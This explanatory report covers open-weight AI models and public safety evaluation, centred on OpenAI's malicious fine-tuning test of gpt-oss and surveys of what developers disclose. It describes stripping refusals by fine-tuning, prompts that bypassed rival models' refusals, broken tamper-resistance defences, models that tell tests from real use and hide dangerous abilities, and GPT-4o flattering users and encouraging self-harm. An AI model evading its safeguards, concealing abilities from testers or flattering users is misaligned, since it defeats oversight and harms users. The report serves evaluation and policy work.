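# Open-weight AI models and the demand for public evaluation and audit

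## What is released with an open-weight model and what evaluators and auditors examine

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in China, the United States and France publish such models, and the best of these models are within months of the strongest closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Researchers, legislators and some developers have therefore asked companies to test capable models before release, publish the results and let outsiders check them, and companies' responses have varied widely.

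### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model multiplies by, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. During training, the developer's software feeds the model huge amounts of text, measures the error in its prediction of each next piece, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Training a leading model's weights costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI by more than 100 experts. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking anyone.

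Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm can use it to improve a model's drafting, and speakers of a minority language to make a model serve them better. It can also teach a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

Developers choose how much of all this to share, and Bengio and colleagues arrange the choices on a scale from closed to open. Flamingo, a Google model that outsiders cannot use at all, is at the closed end. Next are models that people use through a single application, and then models with an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API but keep the weights in-house. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, releases the weights themselves.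 The research project BigScience also published the training code and data for its model BLOOM, under a licence that restricts use. At the open end, Bengio and colleagues call a model fully open only if it comes with its weights, its training code, and its training data or a full account of that data, with no restrictions on use.

Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", but the term overstates what is released. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that places few limits on use. Meta's Llama models meet neither condition, because Meta publishes the code for running them but not the code for training them, and its licence is restrictive. The licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites allegations that Chinese military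 users adopted Llama models although the licence forbade it.

Some researchers think the loose use of "open" hides what outsiders lose when a release contains only weights. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay says of such a release, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." His institute wants releases to meet the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, a grading scheme that requires the code, the tooling, and either the data or an auditable account of it. Landay argues that without these, outsiders can only observe a finished system and guess why it behaves as it does.

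### Who publishes weights, and how far they trail

Chinese developers have led open-weight releases for most of 2026. In August, Stanford HAI described Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion, as the most powerful open-weight models so far. DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax also publish capable models. American and European companies release open-weight models too. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Meta publishes the Llama family and Google publishes the Gemma family. In October 2026, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released models for companies to run on their own servers (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*). At the end of that month, the French company Mistral put the weights of its Large 4 on Hugging Face, the main site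 for sharing models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

It is harder to say how widely people use these models, because a copy on someone's own computer reports to nobody. The available counts each catch a part of it:

- **Downloads.** Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 and US developers for 15.8%, in Stanford figures that appear in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on the site had a Chinese model as their base.
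- **Scientific papers.** Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for signs that researchers had used a language model. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Alibaba's Qwen alone made up half of those choices, while use of Llama and Mistral fell from the year before.
- **Paid traffic.** OpenRouter is a service that forwards developers' requests to many companies' models. In the week to 22 November 2026 its nine most used models included six Chinese ones, with 111 trillion tokens (fragments of text) between them, and three American ones with 19 trillion, as reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

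The OpenRouter figures group models by country, not openness, and exclude companies' own APIs and all privately run copies. Dunivin warns against reading the scientific figures as a turn towards open science. Researchers also choose models for their price, performance and language coverage, and most of the growth came from Chinese models that happen to be open-weight.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is easier to measure, though the result depends on the measure used. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many standard tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of three months since January 2023. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated the gap again in May 2026, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For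 each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index.

That method is generous to open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the statistical resamplings of the test scores. If Edwards and Emberson had required a higher central estimate, the lag would have been six months. The widening since 2025 is also less certain than it looks, because the earlier gap was about 7 points and the new estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

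Newer measurements of the lag are mostly a little above four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 result in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and a September result showing a lag of about seven months on visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

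Two things suggest that the true gap is larger. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also do not always release their strongest models, so the frontier Epoch AI measures may be behind the real one.

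Open-weight models lag closed ones by roughly half a year, which gives anyone worried about misuse some warning. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new closed models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An open-weight model of similar general ability will probably follow within months, but it may not be as capable in biology, so someone has to test it.

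### What changes for a tester once the weights are public

The first difference is that a developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but determined ones keep copies or find them elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

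The second difficulty is that users can disable safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. Closed services rely heavily on filters that screen requests and answers, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the filters off. Safeguards built into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can do it, and thousands of models in circulation were fine-tuned for that purpose. Ordinary fine-tuning for a harmless task also sometimes weakens a model's refusals without the user noticing.

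Developers can make safeguards harder to remove, for example by taking dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this method resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific fields seems to work, but filtering out narrow topics or attitudes such as toxicity does not. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make the work onerous. A test of the model as shipped therefore covers only part of the risk. To address this, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks itself before releasing it.

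Finally, a company that runs an API can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut people off, but it can't do any of this with a downloaded copy. It can also become unclear which model a product is based on as people adapt models and pass them on. Isshiki (2026), in a Japanese article on the models inside commercial AI products, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor announced its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the model underneath. Within a day, an outside developer found an identifier for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's traffic. Cursor confirmed the connection, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. If Cursor had removed the identifier, outsiders might have had no easy way to know which model's test results applied to the product.

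Closed models also carry risks. Landay points out that attackers can breach them and that they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Thieves could steal a closed model's weights, which would create the same problems as an open release, but without any planning for them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a stated method and a result. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, which usually requires access to information the developer has not published.

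Meta had a written safety framework, but Özcan and colleagues observe that it released Llama 4 without any public assessment against that framework. Anyone with the weights could evaluate the model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, but such testing would not reveal whether Meta had carried out the checks its framework called for, or what it had decided on seeing the results. An auditor would need Meta's records to establish either.

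Evaluations and audits can both stay confidential. A confidential result may still lead a company to delay a release or fix a fault, but everyone else has to rely on the company's account of it. Others can check a published result for errors if it includes enough detail, but often it does not. Casper and colleagues could not precisely compare developers' attempts to filter training data, partly because model cards, the documents developers publish with a model to report its design and test results, often omit how much data the developers removed.

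Testers have a decent reason to keep their questions private, because developers can train models to answer published ones. Open-weight models perform worse on private tests, which suggests that some developers do this. A tester can publish the method and results without the questions, which protects the test but makes it harder for others to repeat.

What an outsider can check depends on the access that the developer gives:

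| Access | What an outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| API | The model's answers; how well its safeguards withstand hostile prompts; the effects of fine-tuning, if the developer offers it | The model without its filters; its internal workings; the same test again after the developer changes or withdraws the model |
| Weights alone | Everything about the model's behaviour, including after fine-tuning or removal of safeguards; its internal workings; the same test again on a stored copy | The training data; the reasons for a behaviour that depend on that data; the developer's unpublished tests |
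| Fully open release | The contents of the training data, or the developer's account of them; whether test questions were among them; claims about data filtering | Internal decisions; confidential test results |
| Inside the company | Training and test records; versions from before release; security; whether staff followed the company's safety rules | Anything the company withholds; later use of downloaded copies |

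Weights give testers more than any API in one respect, because researchers can archive them and evaluate them independently, as Dunivin notes. But few outsiders own the hardware to run a model with trillions of parameters, so many test it through a hosting company. *How far behind are open models* raises the possibility that some hosts serve a degraded version, making open-weight models look weaker than they are. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and that a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release, a problem that affects every row of the table.

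Timing is the larger limitation, because the developer can no longer withdraw the weights once the public has them. An outsider who then finds something alarming can warn people but cannot stop the release. Bengio and colleagues mention two ways around this. A developer can give auditors full access before the release, or it can widen access in stages, for instance from vetted testers to a paid service to downloadable weights.

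### The case for public evaluation

People who want public evaluation of open-weight models usually start from the fact that a released model can't be recalled, so the tests before release are the last that can affect the decision to release it. They add that others will modify the model, so the developer's tests of the original are a poor guide unless they cover modified versions too. They also distrust developers, or at least have no grounds to trust them. Özcan and colleagues found that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that outsiders could not verify whether a company's safety framework was in force or worked. Because the weights are public, anyone with the means can repeat a published test, which should make false or careless claims easier to expose.

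These claims about what testing would achieve depend on the quality of the tests. An evaluation of any open-weight model can in principle be repeated, but only if someone pays for it and the developer has described the original evaluation well enough to copy.

People in the field also disagree about what a test should measure. Many favour marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A model that can provide detailed information about viruses adds little if an equally capable one has been on Hugging Face for months. Open-weight developers can fairly cite marginal risk in reply to critics who treat every release as a new danger, but Bengio and colleagues see two problems with it. The first is that it's hard to estimate how a model will change real-world risk after its release. The second is that if each developer compares its model only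 with the best one already available, every release in a long series can add little risk and pass while the total risk rises substantially.

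## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss in maliciously modified form before release

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of its two gpt-oss models for more safety testing, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in their opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. It published both models on 5 August under Apache 2.0, a licence with few restrictions. The larger model runs on a single high-end graphics processor and the smaller one on a machine with 16 GB of memory, so many people could use and alter them.

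OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

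OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as shipped, did not reach High in any category. OpenAI then asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question, and the company answered no to the second.

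### Why OpenAI tested a modified model

Google and Meta had estimated the possible harms of earlier open-weight models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize this method because it tests the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Their results on Gryphon Free Response, a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, illustrate the problem. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI modified the model, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

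A score for the model as shipped is therefore only a lower bound on what it could do after further training. In malicious fine-tuning, testers train the model to be as capable as they can make it at harmful tasks and then rerun the tests, which gives a result closer to the worst case.

The test still gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a modified model could be, because an attacker might find better data or tools than the testers did. OpenAI concedes this in the model card. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Malicious fine-tuning makes a reassuring result more credible, but it does not prove that the model is safe.

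### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI took the attacker's role, using the systems it uses to train its own reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that meet some goal. The researchers worked only on a near-final version of the larger model. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from High capability in that area and they expected fine-tuning to add little.

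OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests. This part of the test was realistic, since hundreds of versions without refusals appeared after the release, according to Özcan and colleagues. OpenAI then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at cybersecurity. It described the training only in outline and did not release the modified weights.

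The threshold for High capability in biology concerns help for novices, but OpenAI simulated well-funded experts. Wallace and colleagues treat the result as an upper estimate of what a novice could gain, which is reasonable, because experts could modify a model and pass it on to people with fewer skills. OpenAI's threat model omitted other routes, however. METR (2025), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

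Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any tests. Without this description, it is hard to tell which attackers a result applies to or to compare it with another developer's result. OpenAI was fairly explicit about skill, infrastructure and money, but it said little about the size of the attacking group or how much time it would have.

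### Results in biology

For the biology version, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser better and gave it specialist data from public and internal sources. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers built a dataset to improve that skill.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse requests, and with the strongest open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that did worse than o3 was presumably below High as well. It did not fine-tune the other open-weight models for harmful tasks, but it used prompts that got around their refusals.

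OpenAI ran four main tests itself. Gryphon Free Response covers knowledge of biological threats. Biorisk Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that practitioners seldom write down. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench tests the same skill on procedures that scientists have used in their own laboratories and that are not online.

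| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% for strong experts; 42% for the median | Below both | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
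| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. In the model card, OpenAI ranks o3 first on the same test, and Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3. The model card gives results for the release version, while the paper gives results for a slightly earlier one. The margin of error on some of the tests is several points.

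SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI, covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also tried the model on longer design tasks and probed it by hand, and judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

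Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. The tests support this conclusion within their scope, but most are harmless stand-ins for the steps where the researchers expect an attacker to get stuck. Written questions also do not test the manual skill that laboratory work requires, which a novice may lack no matter how good the advice is.

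The margin below High was also thinner than the comparison with o3 suggests. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold because it had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Much of the case for gpt-oss therefore depended on the model being poor at spotting such errors.

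### Results in cybersecurity

For the cybersecurity version, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges, counting a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Its small gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, and every model scored 0% unaided. Wallace and colleagues report some successes when the models received hints, whereas OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even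 with hints.

Fine-tuning helped less here than in biology because the original model never refused the cyber tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too early on a promising approach.

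An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far persistence would go with this formula:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, and p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The exponent α is included because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the tenth adds less than the first. With values that fit the reported results, the model would need about 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That may be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for weaknesses on its own machines, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

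The conclusion on cybersecurity was firmer than the one on biology. Every model the researchers evaluated, including o3, was well below the High threshold. They admit some gaps, since the training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and other research has found that more elaborate tools improve performance. But three other ways of improving the model's performance gained at most four points, and none would have allowed it to match o3.

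### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and they had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. As a trial, OpenAI had fine-tuned its closed model o4-mini in the same way, and METR also read transcripts of tests on that model.

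The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that would take no more than 14 working days to carry out and that either concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or drew more capability out of the model. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. Several recommendations concerned the tests on laboratory procedures. An older version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. It also added training data closer to that test and created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions no model could have seen online. OpenAI also updated a virology test, tried stronger tools in the cyber tests, and separated the questions a model refused to answer from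 those it got wrong.

OpenAI turned down a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. A reviewer had argued that the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, and the company replied that removing it would leave a major gap. It also declined to apply one of the stronger methods to every test, because it expected little further gain.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table lists eight. METR's main complaint was about the threshold for calling a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share the numbers, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

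### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested partly on the finding that the model stayed below the High capability threshold even after malicious fine-tuning. It also rested on marginal risk, meaning the risk the release would add to that from models already available. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little once the weights were out.

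The scores support much of the relative argument. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had no clear lead over the best rival open-weight model on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, even though the rivals had not been maliciously fine-tuned. The same fine-tuning would probably have raised their scores and narrowed any lead gpt-oss had. The fairest comparison is between the released gpt-oss without a browser and the other models as released. On most tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

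But the best rival model varied from test to test. OpenAI notes that no single open-weight model was consistently ahead in biology, and Wallace and colleagues describe their fine-tuned version of gpt-oss as generally the most capable of the group. An attacker who wanted one model for a whole project might therefore gain more from gpt-oss than the test-by-test comparison implies. gpt-oss led clearly on TroubleshootingBench, which was also the newest test and the one that other developers had had no chance to prepare for.

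OpenAI at first measured gpt-oss mainly against R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the work. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so OpenAI did its own comparison and found the new models competitive with gpt-oss. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks, without any change to gpt-oss itself.

The same shifting baseline lets small additions build up over a series of releases. Suppose that five developers in turn publish models, each scoring four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, which is about the lead that gpt-oss had over R1-0528 in the SecureBio tests. Each developer could fairly call its own contribution small, but the fifth model would score 20 points above the starting point. A careless release by one developer would also make it easier for the next to argue that its own model adds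 little.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk could bring open-weight models to High or beyond unnoticed, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk too. A fixed limit would stop the series at some point, however small the last increase. OpenAI's High threshold was such a limit, but the company never had to say whether the limit or the size of the increase would take priority if they conflicted, because both favoured release in August 2025.

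### Who set the limit

OpenAI set the threshold for High capability, ran most of the tests, judged the results and stood to benefit from the release. Özcan and colleagues object that the approach relied on a moving target and an internal framework, without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, and few other developers report such tests even now. Özcan and colleagues argue that without a common standard, the public has to take each company's word.

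In OpenAI's defence, its paper describes the attacker, the tests, the rival models and the study's weaknesses, and the model card lists recommendations the company rejected as well as those it accepted. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) later presented the work under the same title at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Anyone can download gpt-oss and run the public tests on it, and a well-funded laboratory could attempt its own malicious fine-tuning.

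That defence answers part of the objection. Outsiders can check whether gpt-oss performs similarly to its rivals on a public test such as ProtocolQA, but they can't repeat the whole exercise, because OpenAI kept some of the data and questions private and used its own training systems. OpenAI has decent reasons for that secrecy, since publishing the full method would help attackers. Those reasons apply less clearly to the threshold at which OpenAI calls a model High. Publishing the threshold would give an attacker little, and without it nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close gpt-oss came.

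METR, one of the reviewers, worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. The reviewers improved the tests and left a useful public record, but OpenAI alone made the decision to release gpt-oss.

### Safeguards that survive modification

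Tests like these would matter less if developers could build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. OpenAI tried to build one by filtering training data. It removed hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets.

Filtering gpt-oss's biology training data had a disappointing effect. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but did not have its biology data filtered this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The researchers found this somewhat reassuring, because it may mean that attackers would gain little by training the model on more biology. But they also list as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might add more capability than their fine-tuning did.

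Other researchers have had better results filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's training data in several stages. According to Casper and colleagues, work of this kind significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It also removed many harmless documents. Several people worked on both papers, so this assessment is not independent. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on implementation details, which would explain why OpenAI's filter had so little effect.

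Their 2026 review also points to several unsolved problems:

- A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.
- Models can piece together knowledge from clues scattered across their training data, so a dangerous ability might emerge from documents that each look harmless.
- Cybersecurity is a hard case, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

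Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from looking things up. A model may still find and use a fact online that it never learned in training. Browsing and the removal of refusals were the two main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology version.

Developers can also try to erase dangerous knowledge after training, or train a model to resist later changes. Özcan and colleagues think these techniques deserve more investment, though critics say the techniques damage useful abilities or that attackers can get around them. These techniques don't remove the need to test what a model can do without its safeguards. Tests of Apertus 1.5, a later open model, also covered a version without refusal training.

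### How later models compare

OpenAI's main reference point in its 2025 tests was o3, a model from April 2025. Judging by CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight models have very probably passed o3 in general ability since then, so the 2025 scores are out of date.

Two later open-weight models give some reason for concern, although their results on general tests don't establish how dangerous they are in biology. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Kimi K2.5, released the following month, had the best results of any model in some tests of searching and browsing, the skill that had helped gpt-oss so much in biology.

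Closed models have also improved, and open-weight models tend to follow. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every model it had previously tested on its virology questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says a later OpenAI model scored about 54% on the virology test. Human experts averaged 22% on the test's original version.

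The reassuring finding on cybersecurity became outdated fastest. In August 2025, every model OpenAI had evaluated was well below High. By December, the company was warning that its upcoming models would probably reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If that forecast was right, open-weight models would reach a similar level during 2026, given their usual lag.

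Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. A developer repeating OpenAI's test today could still use the same design but would need a new reference point for High. The relative argument would also be easier to make, because the open-weight models already available are much stronger.

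## What developers of open-weight models publish about their safety tests

Few developers have reported a test like OpenAI's. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. A family is a set of related models, such as one design in several sizes. Only one family met all four practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

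RAND, an American non-profit research institute, published the review in May 2026. Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and don't account for the risks specific to open weights. They call their alternative proportional evaluation and label its four practices PE1 to PE4. The abstract gives only the totals and doesn't name the model family that passed or give a count for each practice.

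"Most" of 37 means at least 19, so as many as 17 families could have met one, two or three of the practices. The totals therefore don't show whether a good part of the industry has started on this kind of evaluation or almost nobody has.

The family that passed may have been gpt-oss. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. This is uncertain because RAND's four practices may require more than that one test, and another family could have met them by April.

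### What ten popular developers reported

Casper and colleagues also surveyed a smaller group of models in more detail. Stephen Casper co-wrote the RAND review too, so the two surveys are not fully independent. The researchers ranked organisations by their total downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025, took the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year, and picked each one's most downloaded model. They then searched the technical reports and model cards for five safeguards that matter especially for open weights:

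- filtering the training data for safety;
- training the model to resist tampering, meaning changes that remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities;
- testing tampered versions of the model;
- releasing the model in stages;
- making the model traceable, for instance with a watermark, so that researchers can recognise altered copies.

They graded each entry by the length of the discussion. The table gives their results for the two safeguards that any developer mentioned.

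| Model | Developer | Safety filtering of training data | Tests of tampered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A dedicated section | No mention |
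| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

With five safeguards and ten models, there were 50 possible entries, and 43 were blank. Four of the developers had nothing in any column.

The seven entries that were not blank are also weaker evidence than they appear. Casper and colleagues did not judge whether the methods worked, and they warn against reading the table as a scorecard. Some of the entries on training data describe safety training late in a model's development rather than filtering of the original data, which is the method that might survive fine-tuning. Fewer than six developers may therefore have reported filtering their original data.

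The researchers also checked six image and video models that earlier studies had identified as common tools for making deepfakes. Only the reports on FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned safety filtering, in one to three sentences each, and no report mentioned any of the other four safeguards. The researchers chose these models for their record of misuse, so the result can't be generalised to all image models. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Some of the reports may predate the worst of this misuse, since the one on Stable Diffusion dates from 2021.

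### Whether unpublished means untested

Developers rarely report these tests, but Casper and colleagues leave open how often developers run them. They offer three possible explanations for the missing information: developers aren't using the safeguards, they are using them without documenting it, or effective methods don't exist yet.

The third explanation fits training against tampering quite well, because a developer that tried it may have had little to report. Researchers who invent such defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best held out for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights.

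For staged release, by contrast, a blank probably does mean that none took place, because a company can hardly widen access to a model step by step without its users noticing. A quiet trial with a few partners could still have escaped attention.

Missing reports of tests on tampered versions are the hardest omissions to interpret, because a company can run such tests entirely in-house and never mention them. A lack of methods doesn't explain these omissions, since OpenAI has run such tests and researchers have released two toolkits for the purpose.

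In their survey, Casper and colleagues also left out tests of a model as shipped, general safety training, and filters that screen requests and answers, because developers use these for closed models too. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had published separate filter models for others to run alongside their main ones. A developer with a row of blanks may therefore still have done safety work, and even published safety tests.

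Some developers also publish late. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, but its peer-reviewed paper on the model appeared in *Nature* that September, after people had been downloading the weights for eight months. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper on two dangers: stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around R1's refusals, and fine-tuning can weaken the model's protections further.

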